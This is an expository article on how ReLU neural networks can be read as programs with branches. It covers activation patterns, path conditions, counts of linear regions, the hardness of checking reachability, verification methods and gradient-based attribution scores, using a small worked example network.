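# Activation patterns as program paths in neural networks

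## How does a neural network come to have branches and paths?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each possible label. The network computes the output using many small units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron has its own weights and a constant called the bias. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the products and the bias. It applies a simple fixed function, called the activation function, to the total and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights and biases little by little until the network's outputs are close to the right answers on a large set of examples.

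A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input when that input is positive and returns 0 otherwise. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) point out in *Mad Max* that without some such nonlinear step, the whole network would reduce to a single affine map, which is a linear formula plus a constant, such as 5 − 2·x1. Feeding one affine map into another gives another affine map, so without activation functions, extra layers would not let the network compute anything a single layer couldn't.

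### One neuron as an if-statement

On the face of it a network contains nothing for a programmer to trace. It is a long series of multiplications and additions, and Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, list the absence of branching among the obstacles to analysing networks with the tools of software testing. Their way round it was to notice that a ReLU is already a branch. Written as code, one neuron is:

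```
total = bias
for each input i:
    total = total + weight[i] * input[i]
if total > 0:
    return total
else:
    return 0
```

Doing this for every neuron, layer by layer, produces an ordinary program that returns the same output as the network for every input. Gopinath and colleagues did this for image classifiers but left out the softmax, the final step that converts scores into probabilities. Softmax doesn't change the order of the scores, so the program still picks the same label.

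A neuron's *gate* for a given input is 1 if the neuron's total is positive (the neuron is "on") and 0 otherwise ("off"). Each input has exactly one *activation pattern*, which is the list of all the gates in the network for that input. The same list is called the *execution path* when it is read as a record of the branches that the program took.

The network evaluates every neuron's if-statement once per run, whatever the input, and each branch determines only whether the neuron passes on its total or a zero. In ordinary code, by contrast, a branch selects which instructions run next, and a loop can keep a run going indefinitely. Every execution path through the network therefore has the same length, with one entry per neuron, and the number of paths is finite, though it can be enormous. The order of neurons within a layer is a matter of convention, because they do not depend on one another.

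The program's output also cannot jump from one value to another as the input changes gradually. Huybrechs (2025), in *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*, stresses that the two branches of a ReLU agree at the threshold, because both return 0 when the total is exactly 0. The test can therefore use either "greater than" or "greater than or equal to" without changing the output. An ordinary if-statement can return 1 on one side of a threshold and 100 on the other, which no ReLU network can reproduce exactly.

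Within this limit, a program can also be translated into a network. Huybrechs writes algorithms first and then works out the weights that carry them out. One of the resulting networks sorts 16,384 numbers exactly. It has 112 billion parameters (weights and biases), all but 15.4 million of which are zero. Nobody trained this network, and Huybrechs can say what each neuron in it is for. A trained network also has an equivalent program, but nobody chose the conditions in its if-statements to be understandable. The translation alone does not show whether those conditions mean anything to a person.

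### A network small enough to run by hand

Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, use a teaching example with two inputs and three neurons:

```
h1 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 4)
h3 = ReLU(h1 − h2 + 2)
y  = h3 − 1
```

The neurons h1 and h2 form the first layer and h3 the second. The output y has no ReLU of its own. A positive y means "yes" and anything else means "no". Here are its runs on the inputs (1, 4) and (4, 5):

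| | total at (1, 4) | result | gate | total at (4, 5) | result | gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| h3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 3 | 3 (yes) | | −1 | −1 (no) | |

The execution path for input (1, 4) is 1, 1, 1, and the path for (4, 5) is 1, 1, 0. The paths differ only at h3.

Which other inputs follow the same execution path as (1, 4)? To find out, run the program again with the letters x1 and x2 in place of the numbers, and write down what has to be true for each gate to come out as it did:

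- h1 is on: x2 − x1 > 0
- h2 is on: x1 + x2 − 4 > 0
- h3 is on: (x2 − x1) − (x1 + x2 − 4) + 2 > 0, which simplifies to 6 − 2·x1 > 0, or x1 < 3

These inequalities make up the *path condition*. In the code, h3 tests a combination of h1 and h2 rather than the inputs themselves. Because h1 and h2 are both on along this path, we can substitute their formulas to get an inequality in x1 and x2. If h1 had been off, we would have substituted 0 for it and got a different inequality. The condition that a deep neuron tests on the input therefore depends on the branches taken before it.

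The set of inputs that share an activation pattern is called an *activation region*. The region containing (1, 4) is the part of the plane above the lines x2 = x1 and x2 = 4 − x1 and to the left of x1 = 3. One more substitution gives the output everywhere in that region: y = (6 − 2·x1) − 1 = 5 − 2·x1. x2 does not appear in the formula because h1 raises the output by as much per unit of x2 as h2 lowers it. At (1, 4) the formula gives 3, which is the correct output.

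An execution path does not fix the answer. The input (2.75, 5) satisfies all three inequalities, so it follows the same path as (1, 4), and yet y is −0.5 there and the network's answer is "no". Comparing y with zero amounts to one more if-statement, and it is not among the gates. (Gopinath and colleagues hunt for inputs of just this kind when they change a pixel or two to flip a label while holding the activation pattern still.)

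For (4, 5), the first two inequalities stay the same and the last one reverses to x1 ≥ 3. The map on that region is y = −1. The input (5, 3) also gives −1, but its path is 0, 1, 0 because h1 is now off. So different execution paths can lead to the same affine map, even in neighbouring regions. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025) make the general point in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* that every activation region lies inside a region where the network is linear, but one linear region may contain several activation regions.

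The example also shows how a second layer divides the input space. Where h1 and h2 are both on, h3 switches along the vertical line x1 = 3. Where h1 is off and h2 is on, h3 switches along the sloping line x1 + x2 = 6. The two lines meet at (3, 3), on the boundary where h1 switches. An illustrated explainer from the trading firm Jane Street shows the same pattern in larger networks, where second-layer lines run straight inside each first-layer region and bend at its edge.

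### Why a fixed pattern leaves one formula

The substitution works for a network of any size, and matrices show why. Collect a layer's weights in a matrix W with one row per neuron, and its biases in a list b. Then take a square matrix D that has the layer's gates, 0s and 1s, along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by D keeps the rows of the neurons that are on and blanks out the rows of those that are off. That is exactly the effect of the ReLU for this input, so D can stand in for it. For a network like the example, with two layers of neurons and an output layer, the formula is:

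```
f(x) = W3·D2·( W2·D1·( W1·x + b1 ) + b2 ) + b3
```

The weights and biases are the same for every input. Only D1 and D2 vary with x, and all of the network's nonlinearity lies in how they vary. Hold them fixed, as they are throughout an activation region, and everything in front of x is a product of constant matrices, which multiplies out to a single matrix M. The rest adds up to a single constant c:

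```
M = W3·D2·W2·D1·W1
c = W3·D2·W2·D1·b1  +  W3·D2·b2  +  b3
f(x) = M·x + c
```

In the example, W1 has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, 1), b1 is (0, −4), W2 is (1, −1), b2 is 2, W3 is 1 and b3 is −1. On the path of (1, 4), every gate is 1, and the product gives M = (−2, 0) and c = 4 + 2 − 1 = 5, which is y = 5 − 2·x1 again. On the path of (4, 5), D2 is 0, so M is (0, 0) and only b3 remains in c, which is therefore −1. Alexandr and Montúfar give the same formula for any number of layers.

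Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, do the calculation by crossing out the rows of the neurons that are off, multiplying out what is left, and listing the inequalities under which the result holds. In their example, two of the neurons they cross out can never be off, because they have no negative weights, have positive biases and receive only ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so their totals never fall below 7. A path condition can be written for any list of gates, but if no input meets it, the activation region is empty.

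The same program can also be written as a decision tree, a branching series of tests with one formula at each leaf. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that makes this conversion exactly. They note that the resulting trees are harder to follow than trees that test one input at a time, because each test combines many inputs ("is x1 + x2 greater than 4?"). They therefore reduce the trees to scores for how much each input matters.

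Leaky ReLU and max-pooling also create branches. Leaky ReLU multiplies a negative total by a small constant where plain ReLU returns 0, so the matrix D has that constant on its diagonal instead of a 0, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Max-pooling, a step in many image networks, passes on only the largest of a group of values, so it is a branch with one possible outcome for each value in the group. It can also be written using ReLU, since, as Huybrechs notes, max(x, y) equals ReLU(x − y) + y. Networks made of such parts are *piecewise-linear*, meaning they compute one fixed affine map within each of many regions. A smooth activation function such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, has no branches. One can replace the curve with short straight segments, but Monke and colleagues warn that the translation is only approximate and that the number of pieces can grow too large for a tree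 to be practical.

### The other meaning of "path"

The literature also uses "path" to mean a *neuron path*, which is a route from one input to an output through one neuron in each layer, such as x1 → h1 → h3 → y. A neuron path is *active* for an input when every neuron on it is on.

Neuron paths appear as soon as one multiplies out the matrix product M by hand. Each entry of M is a sum with one term for every way of choosing a neuron from each layer. The term is the product of the weights along that route and the gates along it. A single gate of 0 makes the whole term 0, so only the active neuron paths survive:

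```
y = sum over active neuron paths of (product of weights on the path) × (the input where it starts)
    + bias terms
```

A bias behaves like an extra input, fixed at 1, that joins the network partway through. It reaches the output from its own neuron, provided that this neuron and those further along the route are on. For the input (1, 4) the full account is:

| Route | Product of weights | Contribution to y |
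|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → h3 → y | −1 | −1 |
| x2 → h1 → h3 → y | 1 | 4 |
| x1 → h2 → h3 → y | −1 | −1 |
| x2 → h2 → h3 → y | −1 | −4 |
| bias of h2 (−4) → h3 → y | −1 | 4 |
| bias of h3 (2) → y | 1 | 2 |
| bias of y (−1) | | −1 |
| Total | | 3 |

The second and fourth rows cancel, so x2 does not appear in 5 − 2·x1. The affine map gives the net effect of each input. The neuron paths also show why the net effect of x2 is zero: its two influences are equal and opposite. For (4, 5), h3 is off. Every neuron path runs through h3, so none is active and the output is just the last bias.

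An execution path covers the whole network, including the neurons that are off, and each input has only one. A neuron path contains one neuron from each layer, and in a network of realistic size a vast number of them are active at the same time. The execution path determines which neuron paths are active, but inputs with different execution paths can have the same active neuron paths. For example, (4, 5) and (5, 3) have different execution paths, and neither has any active neuron paths.

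Authors do not always say which kind of path they mean. Gopinath and colleagues write path conditions for execution paths, and a little later they compute the weight of each pixel by summing over "paths" from that pixel to the output, which are neuron paths. Lim and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any connected set of hidden neurons (those between the input and the output). They call a set with exactly one neuron in every layer a one-way complete path. Their definition leaves out the input, so the example has two such paths, {h1, h3} and {h2, h3}, while the table above has four routes from an input.

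### Where the idea came from

James King of IBM named the path condition in 1976, long before it was used on neural networks. Ordinary tests run a program on sample inputs and check the results, which leaves its behavior on all other inputs uncertain. *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) proposed running the program on symbols that stand for arbitrary values. Assignments then build up formulas. At an if-statement that could go either way, the run forks, and each copy adds the assumption for its branch to its path condition. A finished copy covers every input that satisfies its path condition, so one symbolic run can do the work of many ordinary tests.

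Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, show the benefit of symbolic execution with a short function that takes two whole numbers, each with 2³² possible values. Random testing is unlikely to find the values that make the function fail. Symbolic execution reduces the search to a few equations, and a constraint solver (a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions) returns a = 2 and b = 0. Microsoft has run such tools around the clock since 2008. Baldoni and colleagues credit them with nearly 30% of the bugs found by file fuzzing (feeding a program malformed files) during the development of Windows 7.

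King acknowledged that in symbolic execution the tree of possible runs is infinite for most programs, because of loops, and that no mechanical procedure can settle every condition that might come up. A ReLU network has no such loops, and the conditions along any one path are linear inequalities, but there are a great many of them. Gopinath and colleagues found that even a path condition with a single unknown pixel could strain a modern solver, because the expressions are so long.

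They therefore used a variant called concolic execution, from "concrete" and "symbolic", in which the program follows the path that an actual input takes and records the conditions along the way. The calculation for (1, 4) above was a concolic execution done by hand. Software testers usually then negate one of the recorded conditions and use a solver to find an input that satisfies the new list. Negating the condition on h3 turns x1 < 3 into x1 ≥ 3, and (4, 5) is one input that satisfies the new list.

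The other source of the idea is the mathematics of splines. A spline is a function made of simple pieces that join at their edges, and mathematicians have long used splines to approximate complicated curves. Balestriero and Baraniuk proved that a large class of networks, including the convolutional networks common in image recognition, are compositions of splines with affine pieces, so for a given input, the output is an affine map of that input. They interpret the rows of M as templates, one per label. The network in effect compares the input with these templates, which change from region to region.

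*On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) surveys research that developed from this view. It describes the network as dividing its input space into convex polytopes (flat-sided shapes without dents), with one affine map on each. A tester would describe each polytope by its path condition. The geometric picture shows how tightly the pieces depend on each other, which a list of branches hides. Neighbouring maps must agree along their shared edge, and all the maps come from one set of weights. In the example, 5 − 2·x1 equals −1 at x1 = 3, which matches the value on the other side. Balestriero and colleagues say that their analysis does not fully cover transformers, the design behind today's language models, although transformers contain networks of this kind as building blocks.

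## How many paths are there, and how many can be reached?

The example network has three gates, so one can write down 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 activation patterns for it. Only six of them can occur:

| h1, h2, h3 | Inputs that follow this execution path | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | x2 > x1, x1 + x2 > 4, x1 < 3 | 5 − 2·x1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | x2 > x1, x1 ≥ 3 | −1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | x2 > x1, x1 + x2 ≤ 4 | x2 − x1 + 1 |
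| 1, 0, 0 | none | |
| 0, 1, 1 | x2 ≤ x1, 4 < x1 + x2 < 6 | 5 − x1 − x2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | x2 ≤ x1, x1 + x2 ≥ 6 | −1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | x2 ≤ x1, x1 + x2 ≤ 4 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | none | |

Both missing patterns have h2 and h3 off. Only h2 can lower h3's total, and when h2 is off that total is at least 2, so h3 must be on. The six reachable patterns give five distinct affine maps, because y = −1 in two of the regions.

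Neuron paths are easier to count. With two inputs, two first-layer neurons and one second-layer neuron, there are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 paths, and all four are active at the input (1, 4).

Both numbers become enormous in larger networks. The number of neuron paths can still be calculated from the layer widths alone. The number of execution paths also depends on the weights, and most known results about it are bounds.

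### The largest possible number of execution paths

A network with N neurons has at most 2^N activation patterns, but with few inputs it can reach far fewer. In a single layer with two inputs, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line. A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the kth line is cut into at most k pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. Eight lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 37 regions, which is the number Jane Street gives for its eight-neuron layer, compared with 2^8 = 256 conceivable patterns.

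With more inputs the lines become hyperplanes, the flat boundaries that divide a higher-dimensional space in two. Thomas Zaslavsky proved in 1975 that m hyperplanes in n dimensions make at most this many regions:

```
C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n)
```

C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. The count is largest when the hyperplanes are in general position, meaning that no special alignment, such as three lines through one point, reduces it. If the layer has at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum equals 2^m and every pattern can occur.

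Further layers can do much more, as Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, showed by treating a layer as a fold. Take ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1). As x goes from 0 to 2, this rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so two stretches of the input line land on top of each other. Whatever the next layer does to values between 0 and 1, it does to both stretches. Each further fold multiplies the copies, much as a few cuts in a folded sheet of paper leave many holes. For n0 inputs and L layers of widths n1 to nL, none narrower than n0, their construction has at least this many linear regions (connected pieces on which the network computes one affine map):

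```
⌊n1/n0⌋^n0 × … × ⌊n(L−1)/n0⌋^n0 × [ C(nL,0) + … + C(nL,n0) ]
```

The half-brackets mean rounding down. Suppose a network has two inputs and 40 neurons. Arranged in a single layer, the neurons make at most 821 regions. In five layers of eight, the formula guarantees that some choice of weights makes at least 2,424,832. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) improves the fold, which raises this figure to 14,453,125. The paper also gives an upper bound of 37^5, or about 69 million, for the same network. The naive ceiling of 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion.

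Adding depth does not always increase the number of regions. Serra and colleagues proved that if there are at least as many inputs as neurons, a single layer can have more regions than the same neurons split into several equal layers. For example, two neurons in the same layer can produce all four patterns. If one feeds the other instead, then whenever the first is off, the second receives a constant 0 and cannot switch, so at most three patterns are possible. A narrow early layer restricts all later layers in the same way.

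These counts depend on the definition of a region. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions in use, which can give different counts for the same network. Some authors count activation patterns, while others count pieces of the function and ignore how the network computes it. For one six-neuron network, the count ranges from 3 to 7. The example here has 6 regions if we count activation patterns and 5 if we count pieces of the function. Execution paths correspond to activation patterns, which always give the largest count of the six.

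### Networks with ordinary weights have far fewer

The folded networks need carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, asked how many regions to expect when the weights are random, as they are before training. Their theorem concerns a ReLU network with one output and no tied weights, so that every connection has a weight of its own (unlike in a convolutional network). It has four assumptions:

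- The weights together have a probability density, so no exact setting has a positive chance of turning up.
- The same holds for any set of biases, given all the weights and the other biases.
- Slopes are moderate. For some constant C_grad, at every input, for every neuron and every whole number m ≥ 1, the average of (length of the neuron's gradient)^m is at most C_grad^m. The gradient lists how fast the neuron's total changes with each input.
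- Biases are spread out. For some constant C_bias, the joint density of any k biases, given all the other weights and biases, never exceeds C_bias^k.

Then there are constants δ0 and T, which depend on C_grad and C_bias, such that for N neurons, n inputs and any cube in the input space with sides longer than δ0:

```
average number of activation regions in the cube
------------------------------------------------  ≤  (T·N)^n / n!   if N ≥ n
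              volume of the cube                  ≤  2^N            if N ≤ n
```

Depth does not appear directly in the formula. It can affect T through C_grad, but with standard starting weights C_grad stays bounded as long as the network is not too deep for its width. Hanin and Rolnick estimate, without a full proof, that the whole input space contains about N^n / n! regions, the same as for a single layer. For 40 neurons and two inputs, that is about 800 regions however the layers are arranged, while folding can produce millions.

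The reason is easiest to see with one input. A new region begins wherever a neuron's total crosses zero, so for one neuron to create many regions, its total has to cross zero many times. That requires either steep slopes or a bias tuned so that many small swings in the total cross zero. Random weights rarely produce either one, and training seems to have trouble finding them.

Training could break the assumptions, because nothing guarantees that C_grad and C_bias stay bounded as the weights change. To check this, Hanin and Rolnick trained several networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. Over 20 passes through the data, the counts started near N²/2, dipped slightly, recovered and never rose sharply.

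They then tried tasks on which extra regions should be useful. A network with three layers of 32 neurons learned digits whose labels they had partly scrambled. The estimate along a line through the input space is 96 regions, one per neuron. The counts stayed close to this and were slightly higher when the network had more noise to memorise. Another network of the same size had to memorise arbitrary yes-or-no labels for random points in the plane. It began near the predicted 96²/2 = 4,608 regions and gained more as it memorised, but the count never grew by more than a small constant factor. When there was too much to memorise, training failed before the count grew any further.

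In Jane Street's animation, by contrast, the untrained network divides the plane into a few polygons and the trained ones divide it into many. But the animation shows only part of the plane, so boundaries may have moved into view, whereas Hanin and Rolnick counted regions over the whole infinite plane.

Whether the number of patterns counts as "few" also depends on the number of inputs, which is the exponent in the bound. The small counts come from lines and planes in the input space. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, more than the 96 neurons in these networks, so for the full input space the theorem's bound is no better than 2^96 patterns per unit of volume.

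### Neuron paths are numerous but easy to add up

The number of neuron paths is the number of input units, times the width of each hidden layer, times the number of output units. The number of active paths for a particular input is the same product, but with each hidden layer's width replaced by the number of its neurons that are on. If every neuron in a hidden layer is off, the product is zero.

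A fully connected digit classifier with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and ten outputs has 256,901,120 neuron paths. If half the neurons in each hidden layer are on, 32,112,640 of these paths are active. The paths far outnumber the network's 27,456 weights because the same weights appear in different combinations on different paths.

That sharing makes it possible to add up all the active neuron paths without listing them. Two paths that end in the same stretch have a common factor, and a·c + b·c equals (a + b)·c. In the example at (1, 4), start at the output and work backwards:

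1. The weight from h3 to y is 1, and h3 is on, so h3 has a score of 1.
2. The weights into h3 are 1 from h1 and −1 from h2. Both neurons are on, so their scores are 1 and −1.
3. x1 reaches h1 with weight −1 and h2 with weight 1, so its score is 1·(−1) + (−1)·1 = −2.
4. x2 reaches both with weight 1, so its score is 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0.

The result (−2, 0) is the earlier matrix M, the sum over all four neuron paths. If any neuron had been off, its score would have been 0. This calculation is the backward pass that training software already uses to compute gradients, and the matrix product with the gates does it for all outputs together. The pass uses each weight once per output, so the amount of computation grows with the number of weights rather than the number of paths. With every weight set to 1, the same pass counts the active neuron paths, but it does not give each path's separate contribution.

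### When is it hard to tell whether a pattern can occur?

Checking whether any input can produce a given complete activation pattern is easy. Once every gate has a value, the path condition is a list of linear inequalities in the inputs. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the best point that satisfies such a list, can determine whether any input satisfies them all, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

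It is harder to test whether an input can reach a *partial pattern*, which sets some gates and leaves the rest free. In the example, "h2 and h3 are both off" is a partial pattern. Testing it takes two linear programs, one with h1 on and one with h1 off, and neither has a solution. With 50 free gates, there could be 2^50 linear programs to try.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, studied the closely related question of whether any input within certain limits produces an output within certain limits. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. Here, the solution to check is a choice of gates, because once the gates are fixed, a linear program can quickly determine whether a suitable input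 exists. If the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, the whole problem can be solved quickly, so the difficulty lies in choosing the gates.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of requirements such as "A or B or C", where each letter is true (1) or false (0). The neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − c) returns 0 if at least one letter is 1, and 1 if all three are 0. If a requirement needs a letter to be false, 1 − a replaces a. Inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so each letter gets two more neurons, ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½), which add up to ½ when a is 0 or 1 and to less in between. The output is the sum of these pairs minus the sum of the requirement neurons. With n letters, it reaches n/2 exactly when every letter is 0 or 1 and every requirement holds. A fast method for deciding whether the network can output n/2 would therefore solve every puzzle of this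 kind.

Stargalla and colleagues use a similar construction with just one neuron in the second hidden layer. Some input turns that neuron on exactly when the puzzle has a solution. So it can be hard to decide whether even a single gate, about the smallest possible partial pattern, is ever 1. These are worst-case results about networks built to be difficult, and a trained network may be easier.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that finding the exact number of regions is #P-hard even for one hidden layer, which makes it at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a Boolean formula. Zaslavsky's formula does not help because it gives the exact number only for hyperplanes in general position. With two hidden layers, it is already NP-hard to tell whether the function has more than one linear piece, and it is also hard to tell whether two such networks compute the same function.

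### How verifiers split cases on gates

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network behaves properly for every input in some range, or else to find an input for which it does not. It has to reason about free gates without trying every combination. One method, which Serra and colleagues use for counting, gives each neuron a variable z for its gate and two non-negative numbers, h and g:

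```
total = h − g
0 ≤ h ≤ M·z
0 ≤ g ≤ M·(1 − z)
z = 0 or 1
```

M is a constant larger than any total the neuron can have. If z is 1, then g must be 0 and h equals the total. If z is 0, then h must be 0. The four lines therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly, and only the last is not linear.

A solver begins by letting every z take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves one linear program. If this looser problem has no solution, no pattern is possible. Otherwise the solver picks a gate, makes one case with z = 0 and another with z = 1, and repeats the process in each. If a case has no solution, the solver rules out every pattern that extends it. In the example, it rules out "h2 off, h3 off" without choosing a value for h1. A narrow range of inputs also reduces the search, because many neurons then cannot switch, and each gate settled in advance halves the number of combinations.

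Serra and colleagues used this method to count exactly the regions of small trained MNIST classifiers, over all inputs between 0 and 1. Each network had two hidden layers and 22 neurons in total, which gives 2^22, or about 4.2 million, possible activation patterns.

*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) avoids the search by restricting the inputs to a two-dimensional slice and listing every affine piece on it. For a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, this gave exact maps of its advice within seconds. Sotoudeh and Thakur also checked three controllers, including one that keeps a pendulum upright, for safety over a series of time steps. Their method checked significantly more steps than ReluPlex, a solver built for neural networks, in the same time, and found a safety violation in one controller. The approach needs the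 slice to have a manageable number of regions, and Hanin and Rolnick's counts in planes suggest that it will.

### The patterns that data visit

A dataset cannot produce more patterns than it has examples, and in practice it seems to produce nearly that many. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (2021) reports that almost every linear region contains at most one training example. Its redundancy ratio, which measures how often examples share a region, was almost zero for an untrained network on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the ratio fell steadily during training. The result did not extend to random inputs, and more regions did not guarantee less sharing, because sharing also depends on where the boundaries lie relative to the data.

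A complete execution path is thus more like an identifier for a single input than a category. Two pictures of a 7 will usually follow different paths, and a rule such as "every input with this activation pattern is a 7" would typically cover only one training image. Serra and colleagues warned that a network able to put each training point in its own region may do badly on new data.

One can also ask which patterns are likely for a given distribution of inputs. A large network has too many patterns to estimate the probability of each by sampling. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) therefore searches layer by layer for a highly probable subset, varying only the neurons whose gates are uncertain. If 10 of the 100 neurons in a layer are uncertain, this leaves 2^10 = 1,024 candidate patterns for that layer instead of 2^100.

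### Do small changes to the weights change the set?

Montúfar and colleagues observed that a small enough change to the weights never reduces the number of linear regions, because each region has some volume and cannot vanish suddenly. Such a change might still add regions. Suppose that two neurons have no biases and switch along the same line, so that they are always on together or off together. Rotating one line very slightly creates two thin wedges in which only one of the neurons is on.

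Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, worked out when this can happen in networks without biases. They consider the patterns that occur on regions with nonzero volume, and call the weights pattern-stable if all sufficiently small changes to the weights leave that set of patterns unchanged. For one hidden layer with n0 inputs and n1 neurons, the weights are pattern-stable exactly when every choice of r rows of the first weight matrix is linearly independent, where r is the smaller of n0 and n1. Linear independence means that no row in the choice is a combination of the others. With two inputs and at least two neurons, the condition is that no two neurons switch along the same line and no neuron has all its weights at zero.

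Finkel and colleagues prove that, at every depth, the exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution are pattern-stable with probability 1. They expect similar results for networks with biases but have not proved them. The example network has biases, and its six patterns still survive small changes, because when h2 is off, h3 stays on as long as its bias and its weight from h1 remain positive. How small a change must be depends on the network, so the theorem does not imply that the set of patterns stays the same throughout training.

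### Why a large count does not mean complicated decisions

Suppose we add a fourth neuron to the example, h4 = ReLU(x1 − 1), and change the output to y = h3 + 0.001·h4 − 1. The new neuron switches along the line x1 = 1, which passes through three of the six regions, so there are now nine patterns. But for values of x1 up to 10, the new neuron changes y by less than 0.01. When neighbouring regions differ in one gate, their affine maps differ only by that neuron's contribution, which can be very small.

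Many boundaries also don't affect the final answer. In the original example, the answer is "yes" throughout two regions and "no" throughout two others. Only the remaining two contain the line where the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

A function can also have a huge number of linear regions without being intricate. The folded networks get their millions of regions by repeating one small pattern. More generally, Alexandr and Montúfar point out that the number of regions can be exponential in the number of parameters, so even a function that looks very complex must have many regularities.

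There is some evidence that the number of regions tracks performance. Serra and colleagues found that accuracy was related to the number of regions in their 22-neuron networks with at least four neurons in each layer. Those networks also divided their neurons between layers differently, which may explain some of the relation. Hanin and Rolnick's experiments are evidence against a link. The number of regions differed by no more than a small factor across a network with random weights, one that had learned to read digits and one that had memorised scrambled labels.

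## What does a single execution path explain?

An execution path determines an affine map that gives the network's exact output for every input that follows the path. The path condition specifies the inputs to which this map applies.

For the input (1, 4) in the example network, the map is y = 5 − 2·x1. With x2 fixed at 4, the path condition reduces to 0 < x1 < 3. Within that range, each unit added to x1 lowers the output by 2, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no" at x1 = 2.5. One can work this out without running the network again.

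The path condition also limits what we can conclude from the map. The coefficient of x2 is zero here, so x2 doesn't affect the output while the condition holds. With x1 fixed at 1, the condition requires x2 > 3. Below that, h2 switches off and the map becomes y = x2 − x1 + 1, so lowering x2 from 4 to 2 lowers the output from 3 to 2.

### Carrying the coefficients through the network

Gopinath and colleagues compute the coefficients of the map while their translated program runs on an input. Along with its result, every neuron passes on a list with one coefficient for each network input. In the example, the list for x1 starts as (1, 0) and the list for x2 as (0, 1). A neuron combines the lists with the same weights that it uses for the numbers:

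```
total = bias
coef  = list of zeros, one per network input
for each i feeding this neuron:
    total = total + weight[i] * value[i]
    coef  = coef  + weight[i] * coef_list[i]
if total > 0:
    pass on total and coef
else:
    pass on 0 and a list of zeros
```

When a neuron is off, its list goes back to zeros, so nothing that reached this neuron affects the later lists through it. For the two inputs that we ran by hand earlier, the lists are:

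| | List at (1, 4) | List at (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| x2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| h1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| h2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| h3 | (−1, 1) − (1, 1) = (−2, 0) | reset to (0, 0) |
| y | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |

The last row agrees with the matrix M for each path. The lists leave out the constant, as does Gopinath and colleagues' general formula for the output. At (1, 4), the coefficients alone give −2·1 + 0·4 = −2, but the true output is 3. To recover the missing 5, each neuron would need one more number, which starts from its bias and otherwise follows the same rules.

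The backward pass gives the same coefficients with less work. For a digit image, it needs one number per neuron for each output, while the forward method needs 784 per neuron. However, the forward method also produces a list of coefficients for every hidden neuron, and these lists make up the path condition. For example, the list (−2, 0) for h3 and its constant 6 give the inequality 6 − 2·x1 > 0.

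Inside an activation region, the coefficient of an input is also the rate at which the output changes with that input, so the full list for an output is its gradient. Gopinath and colleagues turn it into three scores for each pixel, always using the formula for the label that the network chose:

- *co* is the coefficient itself, so a pixel scores high if brightening it would raise the label's score.
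- *abs* is the size of the coefficient, whatever its sign. This is the quantity that researchers draw in a saliency map.
- *coi* is the coefficient times the pixel's value, a score widely known as input times gradient.

The *coi* scores of all the pixels, plus the constant, add up to the output.

Because the coefficients are a gradient, they depend only on the function that the network computes. *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (2023) points out that work on deep learning often fails to separate a network's syntax, meaning its layers and weights, from its semantics, the function they compute. If a network were rebuilt from different neurons without changing this function, the execution paths would change, but the affine map at a typical input would stay the same. So the map explains what the output depends on near an input, and only the path and its condition describe the steps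 in between.

### A test on ten digits

Gopinath and colleagues tried the three scores on a small, 92% accurate MNIST classifier with 784 inputs followed by four layers of ten neurons. For one training image of each digit, they marked the top 5% (39 pixels) and the top 10% of pixels by each score. The top pixels by *coi* followed the shape of the digit most closely.

The resemblance is weak evidence that the score explains anything. A digit's strokes have larger pixel values than the background, so multiplying each coefficient by its pixel value would highlight the strokes to some extent even if the coefficients were arbitrary.

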